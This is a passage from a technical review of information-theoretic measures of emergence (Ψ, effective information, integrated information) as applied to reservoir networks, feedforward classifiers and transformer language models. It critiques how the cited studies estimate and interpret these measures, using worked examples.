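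They ran ten populations for 3,000 generations on the Lorenz task, selecting for low forecast error. In all ten, the average error fell and the average Ψ rose. Each forecast became a better predictor of its own later values, while single neurons carried less information about it. Ten more populations, selected for high Ψ, also ended with lower error, although it sometimes spiked during the runs. In the other five environments, selecting for low error again reduced error and raised Ψ. Randomly connected reservoirs did as well as those wired like a brain.

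Selection could have favoured networks with unusual settings, so Tolle and colleagues also sampled 4,000 networks at random and tested each 100 times per environment. In every environment, forecasts with Ψ above zero succeeded more than 80% of the time in the median network. Forecasts without a positive Ψ usually failed for four of the Sprott systems, but many succeeded for the Lorenz system and the remaining Sprott system. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024) had suggested in a preprint that harder tasks might depend more on emergence. In the published version, they tested this with two measures of each environment's complexity and found no consistent pattern.

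The threshold for success is lenient. A forecast succeeds if its loss is below 1, where the loss averages the error, measured in standard deviations, and gives later steps less weight. A flat line at each variable's average would pass, with a loss of at most 0.66. The 80% figure therefore mainly shows that forecasts with a positive Ψ stay within a reasonable range. The evolutionary runs are better evidence of a link with accuracy because they use the loss itself.

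In another test, which concerns the content of the forecast, Tolle and colleagues retrained a network 100 times on new Lorenz data and shuffled its readout weights each time. Shuffling lowered Ψ sharply. In a network evolved for high Ψ, the trained readout almost always gave a positive Ψ and the shuffled one never did. Since a shuffled readout adds up the same slow neurons, slowness alone can't explain the positive values. But the readout also feeds the reservoir when the network runs on its own predictions. If the shuffled weights were in that loop, they changed the network's dynamics as well as V. Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden variable could raise both Ψ and performance without either causing the other.

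### A bottleneck between reservoir and readout

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied whether compression helps a network predict systems it was not trained on. They trained on three systems (Lorenz, Rössler and one of Sprott's) and held back three others (Chen, another of Sprott's, and a regular, non-chaotic Lissajous curve). Each time they used a system, they projected its three variables into ten dimensions in a random orientation and added noise, so the network received the same system in many different forms.

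The network had a fixed reservoir of 500 neurons. A bottleneck, a small layer that forms weighted sums of the neurons, sat between the reservoir and the readout and was trained for 100 epochs (rounds of training). The network could fit its training data without the bottleneck, but it needed the bottleneck to predict new orientations and the held-back systems. The error was lowest when the bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input. Even then, the activity in the bottleneck was essentially three-dimensional and closely matched the three hidden variables.

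For Ψ, the parts were the 500 reservoir neurons, and V was a three-dimensional projection of the bottleneck, chosen to keep as much of its variation as possible. Successive network updates were the time axis, and training epochs were the tracking axis. Over training, the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its highest value. Rajpal and Goodman connect this reversal in Ψ with grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later begins to generalise.

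Rajpal and Goodman divide each value of Ψ by the size of Ψ in the first epoch. The resulting curve can rise while Ψ is still negative. If Ψ begins at −100 bits and ends at −50, for example, the curve rises from −1 to −0.5, but Ψ is negative throughout and so never shows that V is emergent. Rajpal and Goodman accept that Ψ can be negative in large systems and use it only to compare networks.

A less visible problem is that their formula isn't the one Rosas and colleagues proposed. The original subtracts each part's information about the future of V. Rajpal and Goodman's subtracts each neuron's information about *its own* future:

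I(V now; V later) − [ I(Y₁ now; Y₁ later) + … + I(Y₅₀₀ now; Y₅₀₀ later) ]

The two formulas give different results for the earlier pair of units that swap values at every update. With the pair as V, the original Ψ is zero, because each unit alone carries 1 of the 2 bits about V's future. But neither unit predicts its own next value, so the new formula gives 2 bits. It counts plain transfer between parts as emergence, so a positive value no longer guarantees synergy.

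The change also affects how to read the training curve. Training never alters the reservoir, and the bottleneck sends nothing back into it, so for a given input the subtracted sum is the same at every epoch. If Rajpal and Goodman computed the formula as printed, the fall and the rise come entirely from how well V's present value predicts its future, which first gets worse and then better. This tells us something about what the bottleneck learns, but it doesn't compare the whole with its parts. The early fall may also have little to do with memorising, because an untrained bottleneck adds up slow neurons at random, and such a sum can be quite predictable before it is useful.

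### The link to generalisation

Rajpal and Goodman relate each half of the formula to prediction error separately. They first divide each half by its value for the system's true hidden variables, because both halves vary a lot between the six systems. Networks whose V predicted itself better had lower error, on both the training systems and the held-back systems. Considered alone, a higher subtracted sum went with lower error, but once the regression held V's self-prediction constant, a higher sum went with higher error.

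They interpret a low sum as a sign of a distributed representation, in which V's behaviour cannot be predicted from any single neuron. This would be a natural reading of the original Ψ, but in the printed formula the sum measures how well untrained neurons predict themselves, which depends on the reservoir and the signal. The result for V's self-prediction is better supported. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

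Rajpal and Goodman found a similar curve in recordings from eight rodents that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. The recordings came from the hippocampal region CA1 and the medial prefrontal cortex. They counted each neuron's spikes in half-second bins and trained a small network with a bottleneck to predict the animal's position and velocity in the next bin. The bins are the time axis, and the sessions are the tracking axis. In both areas, the measure fell over the early sessions, reached its minimum before the prediction error did, and later rose.

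The parallel is suggestive but loose. The recurrence here is in the animal's brain, not in the added network. Rajpal and Goodman fitted a parabola to eight points per animal, which can locate a dip only roughly. An animal that knows the maze may also run it more regularly, which would make its position easier to predict from one bin to the next. Any quantity trained to follow its position would then be easier to predict too, regardless of any change in the neurons' joint code.

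### When the signal supplies the predictability

The same worry applies to artificial reservoirs. Tolle and colleagues disconnected the signal before they measured Ψ, so the network was producing the regularity they found by itself, even if it had learned it from the signal. Rajpal and Goodman's network can't run on its own predictions, and the signal drives it throughout.

An outside signal acting on the network doesn't invalidate the original test. The proof by Rosas and colleagues requires that the present V affect the later V only through the present and later states of the parts, which holds whenever V is computed from those parts, with or without a signal. But when there is a signal, a positive Ψ may come entirely from it. Suppose the signal is the two bits of the earlier parity example, whose parity tends to persist, and the network is two units that each copy one of them. The units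 have no memory and no connection to each other, but with V as their parity, Ψ is 0.53 bits, all of it from the signal.

Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013), in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, studied the same difficulty for a simpler quantity, the information that a unit's past gives about its next state. Their first unit only forwards its input. If the input repeats its last value with probability 0.7, the unit's measured storage is about 0.12 bits, although it stores nothing. Their second unit outputs 1 if the current input differs from its own last output and 0 if they match, so it has to store one bit. But when the inputs are fair coin flips, its outputs look like fair coin flips too, and the measured storage is zero.

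Their remedy is to condition on the current input, which means computing how much information the past adds once that input is known. This gives zero for the forwarding unit and one bit for the second, whatever the input. Without conditioning, the answers for these two units are wrong however long the history. This contradicts their claim, repeated in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), that longer histories would eventually give the right answers. The forwarding unit's last output already contains everything its past reveals about the next one, so the figure stays at 0.12 bits. The second unit's outputs are independent coin flips, so past outputs reveal nothing about the next one.

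One could condition every term of Ψ in the same way. In the network that copies two bits, the current input determines the next state completely, so every term correctly becomes zero. But for a network that has to predict a signal, conditioning may remove too much, because the network needs to follow the signal's regularities. Dividing by the predictability of the signal's hidden variables, as Rajpal and Goodman did in their regression, keeps those regularities and measures how much of them the network has captured.

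Outside drive doesn't explain the shape of their training curve, because the training systems stay the same from the first epoch to the last. It does affect how to interpret the high point at the end, because by then V closely resembles the three hidden variables of the outside system. Much of V's information about its own future could be obtained by recording that system directly, without the network.

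Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in six simulated environments, ranging from a pendulum to balance to a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Some agents had a recurrent network, while others had a feedforward one, which computes its activity from the current observation alone. For both kinds of network, Pigozzi and Levin recorded 64 units over the steps of an episode, averaged them in two groups, and applied ΦID at a lag of one step. Their measure of emergence was the sum of downward causation and persistent synergy.

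In a feedforward agent, one moment's activity can affect the next only through the world, when the agent's action changes its surroundings and it receives a new observation. The measure can still be positive. Pigozzi and Levin scored how closely changes in the measure aligned with rising reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores ranged from 1.00 for a lunar lander to −0.95 for the Minecraft-like game, with no significant difference between recurrent and feedforward agents. This comparison covers the direction of change, not the amount of emergence, and it may have missed a real difference. Still, it gives no sign that the pattern depends on the network's own recurrence.

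### How long is one step?

A reservoir updates in steps, but the systems it predicts change continuously, so the researcher chooses how much of a system's time passes between updates. Rajpal and Goodman set this interval by taking a fixed number of evenly spaced samples per autocorrelation time, which is the time it takes for a signal's correlation with its own past to fall below 1/e, or about 0.37. The table gives each system's autocorrelation time and the interval for 20 samples, one of the settings they used.

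| System | Use | Autocorrelation time | Interval with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | held back | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| Lorenz | training | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| Lissajous | held back | 0.348 | 0.017 |
| Rössler | training | 0.921 | 0.046 |
| Sprott A | held back | 1.163 | 0.058 |
| Sprott B | training | 1.188 | 0.059 |

This adjustment makes a lag of one update equal to a twentieth of the autocorrelation time in every system. Without it, the fraction of the characteristic time covered by one step would be twelve times as large for the Chen system as for Sprott B.

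Keeping fewer samples makes the task harder, because the signal changes more from one input to the next. Rajpal and Goodman found higher normalised Ψ on the harder tasks and concluded that harder tasks require more emergent representations. But the number of samples also sets the lag at which they compute Ψ, so their comparison changes both the task and the measurement.

The lag can matter a great deal even when nothing else changes. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, derived exact formulas for random walkers, particles that take a random step at each moment. Suppose N walkers start at zero and don't influence one another, and let V be their average position. Between an earlier time t and a later time t′, with τ = t′/t,

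I(V now; V later) = ½ ln [ τ / (τ − 1) ]

I(one walker now; V later) = ½ ln [ Nτ / (Nτ − 1) ]

These formulas give results in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts them to bits. Each walker's information about its own future is the same as V's, because the average of independent walkers is also a random walk. For ten walkers first observed at step 100, the two versions of Ψ are as follows.

| Later observation | Original Ψ | Version with each part's own future |
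|---|---|---|
| Step 101 | 2.58 bits | −29.96 bits |
| Step 110 | 1.04 bits | −15.57 bits |
| Step 200 | 0.13 bits | −4.50 bits |

The original Ψ is positive although the walkers never interact. Liardi and colleagues suggest calling such an average "statistically autonomous" instead of emergent. Ψ is largest at the shortest interval because V has hardly moved and so predicts itself almost perfectly, while any one walker still gives only a rough idea of where V is. The version that uses each part's own future is smallest at the shortest interval, because every walker then also predicts itself almost perfectly and the formula subtracts this self-prediction ten times.

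Rajpal and Goodman's version therefore tends to rise as the samples move further apart, whether or not the network has become more emergent. Dividing by the first epoch's value doesn't remove the effect. If training adds 1 bit to V's information about its own future, that is a 3% rise from a starting value of −29.96 bits but a 22% rise from −4.50 bits. The higher curves for harder tasks could come partly from this smaller divisor.

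Tolle and colleagues use the original formula, so their short lag may inflate Ψ. Their Lorenz series advances by 0.005 time units per step, which makes a one-step lag about 1/38 of the autocorrelation time, using Rajpal and Goodman's figure. The Sprott series advance by 0.05, or roughly 1/24 of the autocorrelation time for Sprott B. These lags are much shorter than the timescales of the systems' own dynamics, where Liardi and colleagues found that information measures reflect a system's mechanism more reliably. The shuffled readouts are evidence that smoothness alone did not produce the positive values, but Tolle and colleagues note that their results may depend on the timescale. Recomputing Ψ from the same recordings at lags such as 1, 10 and 40 updates would test this without retraining the networks.

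## Random noise sent from one layer to the next

The layers of a feedforward network act in a fixed order, although the network has no updates of its own. *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) was the first study to use that order as a time axis. It took one layer as the cause and the next as the effect, and measured the effective information (EI) between them, which is the information the effect carries about the cause when the cause is set to uniformly random states. A preprint with the same title, credited to Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), had appeared two months earlier.

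Marrow and colleagues wanted to understand why trained networks work on inputs that were not in their training data. A popular approach at the time, the information bottleneck, measured how much information each layer holds about the inputs in a data set, so its values change when the data change. They looked for a quantity that depends only on the network.

### Setting a layer at random

The researchers trained two small classifiers. One sorted iris flowers into three species from four measurements, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images to 5 × 5 pixels and used only digits 0 to 4. Most of the networks used sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

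To measure one step, they gave every neuron in a layer its own random value, drawn uniformly from its range, and computed the next layer from those values. They repeated this ten million times, divided each neuron's range into equal bins, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred:

EI = I(layer 1; layer 2), with all neurons in layer 1 set to independent uniform noise

Researchers must choose the range for some types of neuron. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output has no maximum. *Source code for deep_ei*, the software published with the study, uses a range of 0 to 10.

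For a single connection between two ReLU neurons, with a weight of 1 and 8 bins, each input bin leads to its own output bin, and EI is 3 bits. If the weight is ½, the outputs reach only four of the bins, and EI is 2 bits. Marrow and colleagues found that EI peaks at a weight of 1 for ReLU neurons and at about 2.72 for sigmoid neurons. A sigmoid neuron with a much larger weight gives nearly the same output for most inputs, so the largest weights in a network don't necessarily have the strongest effects.

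With 64 bins, the two ReLU connections would have 6 and 5 bits. Marrow and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bins sets the height of such curves but not their shape. Without bins, a noiseless connection between continuous values would carry unlimited information.

The number of joint states limits the method to narrow layers. Six neurons with 8 bins each have 262,144 joint states, and Mattsson and colleagues show that EI settles within ten million samples for layers up to that width. The digit network's input layer has 25 neurons, so even two bins per neuron would give it about 34 million joint states, more than the number of samples. With 8 bins, almost every sampled input state would occur only once, so the counts couldn't be used to tell whether the same binned input can lead to different outputs. The estimate would then be the entropy of the output, which is an upper limit on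 EI.

### Sensitivity, degeneracy and a new integrated information

Marrow and colleagues split EI into sensitivity and degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection carries when only its own input neuron is noisy. The other neurons in the layer stay at 0, according to the deep-ei documentation. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus EI, which they interpret as information lost because connections overlap. They plot the two against each other in what they call the causal plane. EI is zero on the plane's diagonal, and a layer that moves parallel to the diagonal keeps the same EI.

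Using layers as the time axis also forced a change in another measure. Standard integrated information is always zero in a network without loops, as in the dispute over LaMDA. Marrow and colleagues therefore defined a feedforward version:

φ = EI − Σ I(neuron i in layer 1; neuron j in layer 2), with all of layer 1 noisy

The sum runs over every connection and, unlike sensitivity, treats the other inputs as noise. It also avoids the standard measure's search over all ways of dividing the layer. But φ can be negative, which Marrow and colleagues take to mean that the joint effects are mostly noisy.

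Some very small layers show how these quantities behave. All values are in bits.

| Next layer | EI | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | Sum in φ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one binary input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Records whether two binary inputs differ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On only if two binary inputs are both on | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Average of two continuous inputs, 8 bins | 2.25 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
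| Average of two continuous inputs, 64 bins | 5.22 | 10 | 4.78 | 1.39 | 3.83 |

In the first row, φ is −1 although the layer contains no noise, because two outputs carry the same bit and the sum counts it twice. Degeneracy is 1 bit for the same reason, even though either output is enough to recover the input perfectly. In the third row, sensitivity is zero because the output can't turn on while the other input stays at 0. This makes degeneracy negative, but an amount of lost information can't be negative.

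The last two rows describe the same layer, yet φ more than triples with the finer bins. EI keeps growing as the bins shrink, while the sum levels off because each input blurs the effect of the other. The number of bins can even change the sign of φ. If three output neurons each hold the average, φ is −1.03 bits with 8 bins and 1.04 bits with 64.

A later measure removes the double counting. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, subtract each input's information about the whole next state, instead of its information about each output separately. They prove that the result is never negative for discrete systems, because independent inputs can't carry more information separately than together.

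The correction can reveal synergy that φ misses. Suppose a layer has three binary inputs, and the next layer holds two copies of the first input and a third neuron that records whether the other two differ. EI is 2 bits, but the two copies contribute 2 bits to the sum that φ subtracts, so φ is zero. The 2026 measure subtracts the first input's bit only once and gives 1 bit, which is the synergy between the other two inputs.

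### What changed during training

Marrow and colleagues trained each classifier three times from different starting weights and tracked these quantities over the course of training. EI changed most when the prediction error was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat later, when the networks were overfitting (improving on the training data but not on new data). Networks with tanh and ReLU neurons behaved similarly.

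The match with the falling error is weaker evidence than it looks. EI depends only on the weights once the type of neuron, the range and the bins are fixed, and gradient descent changes the weights fastest where the error is steepest. Many other quantities computed from the weights would also change fastest then. The flat period also depends on the version of EI. torch-foresight's *Effective Information* documents a version computed directly from each neuron's outgoing weights, without injected noise. In its example, EI rises slowly during overfitting in a network with no hidden layers.

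In the causal plane, the layers of the iris network stayed close to the diagonal. Those of the digit network moved further and ended up further apart. Many layers first gained sensitivity, which raised EI, and later gained degeneracy, which lowered it. The digit network also developed a higher φ. Marrow and colleagues conclude that a network's causal structure adapts to its task, and that harder tasks require more joint effects.

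However, the two networks also differ in size. The iris network has 60 connections and the digit network has 216, and both sensitivity and the sum in φ are totals over connections. Training networks of the same widths on both tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

Another experiment varied the number of layers. A digit network with one hidden layer moved far in the causal plane, while the layers of a network with five hidden layers hardly moved. Both were as accurate as the original. Marrow and colleagues describe the extra layers as redundant, with no net contribution to EI.

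The layers form a single chain, so all the information about the digit in the network's answer must have passed through each of them. If a layer's EI is close to zero, the measure doesn't capture the information that layer passes on. One possible reason is that the bins are too coarse. With starting weights like those in the study, uniform noise gives a sigmoid neuron's output a standard deviation of about 0.04, a third of the width of one of 8 bins. Later layers can still amplify such small variations enough to determine the network's answer.

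### One step, but no process

The injected noise justifies treating a step between layers as cause and effect. Only the noise in the first layer varies, and each neuron's noise is independent of the others', so any information in the second layer must come from the first rather than from a shared input.

The state is also complete, which is rare when these measures are applied to neural networks. In a plain feedforward network, one layer's activations fully determine the next layer's. This wouldn't be true if connections skipped a layer, but deep-ei doesn't support such networks.

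A process in time consists of the same variables at every moment. In the digit network, 25 pixels feed into six neurons, and the third neuron in one layer has no special relation to the third neuron in the next. To read the network as a process, one would have to treat its layers as time steps of an unrolled recurrent network and decide which neurons in successive layers are copies of the same variable, which the wiring doesn't determine.

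EI can do without such a match, but Ψ and the storage terms of integrated information decomposition can't.

Because each layer has its own weights, Marrow and colleagues measure every step separately, with fresh noise. The results don't combine into a value for the whole network. Suppose a layer holds one bit, the next holds two copies of it, and a final neuron turns on only if both copies are on. The first step has an EI of 1 bit and the second has 0.81 bits, but the two steps measured together have an EI of 1 bit, because the final neuron always matches the original bit. The second step seems to lose information only because the noise sets the two copies to different values half the time, which never happens in the actual network. deep-ei can measure a two-step span like this directly, which amounts to a lag of two layers.

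Marrow and colleagues defend uniform noise as an unbiased sample of a layer's possible states, which reflects how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. This is reasonable for the input layer, but a hidden layer has some states that no input can produce. The iris network's first hidden layer has five neurons but only four inputs, so its reachable states form at most a four-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. Almost every random state that the researchers fed into the next step was therefore one the network could never produce.

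The preprint calls the noise samples a "time-series", which is slightly confusing because the layers are the time axis. The samples are an ensemble. No sample influences the next, and shuffling them would change nothing as long as each input stayed with its output.

### The missing macro level

Marrow and colleagues didn't test causal emergence in Hoel's sense, because they computed EI only between individual neurons' binned states and didn't group those states, or the neurons, into larger units.

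The neuron that turns on only if both its inputs are on shows what a test would involve. The input states 00, 01 and 10 all turn it off, so one can merge them into one state, which raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. As in the four-state chain at the start, the whole gain comes from setting one state (here 11) more often.

Real layers have far too many states to try every grouping. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) count 4,140 ways to group 8 states, and a six-neuron layer with 8 bins per neuron has 262,144 states. A test would also need a separate grouping for each layer, because successive layers have different states.

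Hoel's later theory, presented in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), moved away from layers. It responds to criticism of the uniform distribution by starting from two more basic quantities, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability that a cause produces its effect, and necessity is high when the effect rarely occurs without that cause. The theory compares scales in Markov chains, which have the same list of states before and after each step. Jansma and Hoel extend the comparison to every possible grouping, but their method requires a fully known table of transitions on a single list of states, and layers of different widths don't share such a list.

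Other researchers found a way to calculate a network's EI without bins. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) searches for a macro-level description with high EI that still predicts the micro level accurately. Its method, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes it, treats a trained network as an exact function f plus random error of typical size ε. For one input, with values spread evenly over a range of width L, this gives

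EI ≈ ln( L / √(2πe) ) + average of ln( |f′(x)| / ε )

in nats, where f′ is the slope of the function. The size of the error now limits the information, as the width of the bins did before. The range is still arbitrary, however, and doubling L adds one bit if the average of the slope term stays the same.

For several inputs, the formula uses the determinant of the matrix of all the slopes, which exists only if there are as many outputs as inputs. A system observed at two successive moments has equal numbers of both, but the step from 25 pixels to six neurons doesn't. EI also grew with the number of dimensions, which unfairly favoured the micro level. The researchers therefore divided EI by the number of outputs. This also makes the range cancel when one subtracts the micro value from the macro value.

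This work led to a comparison of effective information (EI) between scales, which the 2020 study lacked, but with a different time axis. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next state of an outside system, such as a simulated epidemic or a flock. One part of the network compresses the present state into a few macrovariables, a second predicts their next values, and a third translates the prediction back into the original variables. Training favours macro-level predictions with high EI. Causal emergence is the EI per dimension of the macro-level predictor minus that of a predictor with as many variables as the original data. A full pass through the network represents one time step of the outside system, and the layers inside it are only part of the calculation.

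## Transformer blocks treated as steps of a Markov process

In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the layers of language models as a time axis. They ran each model on several hundred thousand short texts, rather than injecting noise, and compared the states after successive transformer blocks (layers). They call their score Information Emergence and offer it as a measure of how well a model extracts meaning from tokens. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Emergence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), presented the same quantity as a measure of emergence itself.

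### The hypothesis and the score

Chen and colleagues assume that passing through the blocks is a Markov process. This holds for any ordinary transformer, because h(t, ℓ + 1), the residual stream of token t after block ℓ + 1, depends only on the streams after block ℓ of that token and the tokens before it. The process is deterministic, however, since the text fixes every state.

The Markov property holds for the whole row of token states, but the score uses only the last one. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) shows why this matters by tracking how much a token's state reveals about the word that was input at its position. In a model trained to fill in hidden words, this information fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. Information about the starting state cannot increase along a Markov chain, so the extra information must have come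 from other tokens.

For a text of T tokens, the score at block ℓ is

E(ℓ) = I( h(T, ℓ); h(T, ℓ + 1) ) − (1/T) · Σₜ I( a(t, ℓ); a(t, ℓ + 1) )

where a(t, ℓ) is the state of token t when the model reads that token alone. Chen and colleagues call the last token's state the macro variable, because attention has let it take in the whole text. The states of tokens read alone are the micro variables.

Their example is the phrase "large language model". The researchers first run the transformer on the whole phrase and record the state of "model" after each block. They then run it on "large", "language" and "model" separately and record those states too. The score is the information that the state of "model" carries from one block to the next in the full phrase, minus the average of the corresponding amounts for the three words alone.

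These amounts can't be calculated from a single phrase, because if the text never changes, neither do the states, and their mutual information is zero. The calculation needs an ensemble of many texts of the same length, and the choice of texts matters more than the model.

### A network that estimates information

The states of a language model contain thousands of continuous numbers, so counting bins, as in the small classifiers, is hopeless. Chen and colleagues used a method that Belghazi and co-authors introduced in 2018. A second neural network, f, receives two states and outputs a number. In a real pair, both states come from the same text, after successive blocks. In a false pair, they come from different texts. The estimate, in nats, is

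average of f over real pairs − ln( average of e^f over false pairs )

With unlimited data, this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information, whatever f is. Training adjusts f to make the quantity as large as possible. Chen and colleagues used a ten-layer network for f and report that a good estimate requires more than 300,000 sequences. The estimate for each pair of blocks at each token position took about 40 minutes on one graphics card.

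The guarantee fails with limited data. Suppose f learns to output 50 for every real pair in the sample and 0 for every false one. The estimate is then 50 − ln 1 = 50 nats, and it would be 500 if f output 500. With unlimited data, some false pairs would look like real ones, and their huge e^f would lower the estimate. But such pairs may be too rare to appear in the sample.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that this kind of estimate can't guarantee more than ln N nats from N samples. For 300,000 sequences, the limit is 12.6 nats, or 18.2 bits. Guaranteeing 40 bits would require about a trillion sequences. They also found an error in the theorem that Belghazi and co-authors had used to claim accurate estimates from far fewer samples.

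Chen and colleagues' procedure makes the problem worse. They form the false pairs once, before training, then train f on the full set for up to 10,000 rounds and keep the highest value reached. Nothing prevents f from memorising which pairs are real, and they do not report testing it on held-out sequences.

### Models, texts and findings

The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 2B and OpenLlama 3B. Chen and colleagues report 18 blocks for Gemma 2B, which is consistent with the 19 layers listed in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) if that count includes the embedding. They report 12 blocks for GPT-2 XL, the same number as in GPT-2 small, but Radford, Wu and colleagues report 48 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The detailed results for GPT-2 XL cover 11 steps between blocks, so they come from either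 part of that model or a smaller one.

Some texts were lists without repeats, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". The researchers built every possible list of four countries, five animals or five colours from a set of 25 countries, 16 animals and 15 colours. Other texts were the first eight tokens of sentences, with 300,000 taken from each of two collections of questions and answers. The score rose with each token in the sentences and levelled off around the sixth. In the lists, it rose with each new item but not with the comma after it. Chen and colleagues interpret the lists as a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and conclude that each new example makes the meaning more definite.

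They also report that larger models score higher. On eight arithmetic tasks, the score rose steeply between one and ten billion parameters, roughly where the models began to solve the problems. Text written by other language models scored far above human text. When GPT-2 XL processed the texts, the score at the last token was 19.4 bits for human answers, 39.2 for GPT-4's and 45.3 for Claude 3 Opus's.

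### What the exact values would be

The exact values don't require an estimator. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a decoder-only transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same last-token state, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same at any layer they tested. They reconstructed prompts exactly from the states of all tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

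If the last token's state identifies the text at every block, then the state after one block determines the state after the next, and the information they share is simply the entropy of the texts. The same holds for tokens read alone. The score becomes

E = entropy of the texts − average entropy of their single tokens

Neither the model nor the block appears in this formula. Suppose a text consists of three words, each drawn independently from a list of 1,024. The text has 30 bits of entropy and each word has 10, so E is 20 bits. Meaningful phrases made from the same words would have a lower E if the words were equally common, because their words partly predict one another.

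The country lists allow a direct check of the published scores, because every possible list occurs exactly once. There are 25 lists of one country, 600 of two, 13,800 of three and 303,600 of four, and the base-2 logarithm of each number is the exact entropy. The table compares these entropies with the published scores at each new country, in bits.

| Countries so far | Exact entropy | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 2B | OpenLlama 3B |
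|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 9.23 | 9.44 | 9.46 | 9.44 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13.75 | 15.09 | 15.32 | 15.27 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 18.21 | 27.59 | 28.44 | 44.08 | 52.28 |

The first row also shows that the published values don't follow the score's definition. For a text of one token, the whole and the part are the same, so E should be zero. For the animal lists, the published scores match the first term of the formula, averaged over blocks, to within about 0.01 bits at every position. Chen and colleagues evidently left out the subtraction in these results.

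For one or two countries, all four models come close to the exact entropy. The steps in the curve can therefore be explained without learning from examples, because a new country adds information and a comma doesn't. The models differ clearly only at the fourth country, where every value is impossibly high, since the states can't share more information than the texts contain. At the final comma, OpenLlama's value is 85.61 bits, although the texts still contain only 18.21 bits.

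The increase with model size is therefore probably an artifact of the estimator. One possible cause is that larger models have wider states, which give f more inputs and so more ways to memorise the pairs. The state has 1,600 numbers per token in GPT-2 XL, compared with 768 in the smallest GPT-2.

Estimates can also be too low. The first animal is one of 16 and carries exactly 4 bits, but the estimate was 2.83. In one variant of the country lists, the researchers put a space before the fourth country, which changes its token. The value for GPT-2 XL was 22.44 bits at that country and 5.19 at the comma after it, although the number of possible lists is the same at both positions.

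The levelling-off in ordinary sentences has a similar explanation. With GPT-2 XL, the first term settles between about 17 and 18 bits, close to 18.2 bits, the entropy of 300,000 equally frequent sequences. Once nearly all the sequences in a sample differ, adding tokens can't make them more distinct. The levelling-off may therefore depend on sample size rather than on how quickly a sentence's meaning becomes clear.

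Chen and colleagues say machine-written text scores high because language models tend to choose probable tokens. But choosing probable tokens makes a text more predictable, which lowers its entropy and would lower the exact score. The estimates may still help distinguish machine text from human text, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but 300,000 samples cannot support values near 40 bits as amounts of information.

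The same caution applies to the link they draw with hallucination. GPT-2 XL correctly added a new country to 88% of country lists after four items, but to only 22% after six, often because it repeated itself. Over the same range, the score for lists rose from 26.8 to 82.5 bits, and its standard deviation from 2.6 to 7.2. A list of six different countries out of 25 contains at most 27 bits, so the fluctuations may come from using the estimator far outside its reliable range.

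### Ordered and shuffled sentences

The most informative experiment compares sentences with the same tokens in shuffled order, and Chen and colleagues published both terms of the score for it. At the seventh token, in the last step they measured in GPT-2 XL, the first term was 17.27 bits for ordinary sentences and 11.55 for shuffled ones. The second term, the average for single tokens, was about 10.0 bits for both. The score was therefore 7.2 bits for ordinary sentences and 1.5 bits for shuffled ones.

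They take this as evidence that the score responds to meaning. An exact score would not have fallen, because shuffling a complete sentence at random can't reduce its entropy and usually increases it. The states of ordinary sentences must therefore have been easier for the estimator to match from one block to the next. That could reflect something real about how the model processes familiar text, or it could reflect grammar or common word pairs, which shuffling destroys along with meaning. Comparing meaningful sentences with grammatical nonsense would help separate these possibilities.

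### How the score differs from Ψ

Chen and colleagues introduce their score with a version of the earlier parity example, in which three bits change at random but keep their parity. The score there is 1 bit, the same as Ψ, and the parity and the three bits belong to one event. In the language models, the macro variable comes from one run and the micro variables come from others, in which each token has no context. Subtracting one from the other therefore compares a token with context to tokens without it, rather than comparing two descriptions of the same process.

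A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a text consists of three independent coin flips, each token's state stores all the flips up to that position, and every block passes the states on unchanged. The third token's state carries 3 bits from block to block, and each flip read alone carries 1 bit, so E is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. But the state only stores three unrelated facts, so there is no synergy. Subtracting the sum of the single-token terms instead of their average would give zero.

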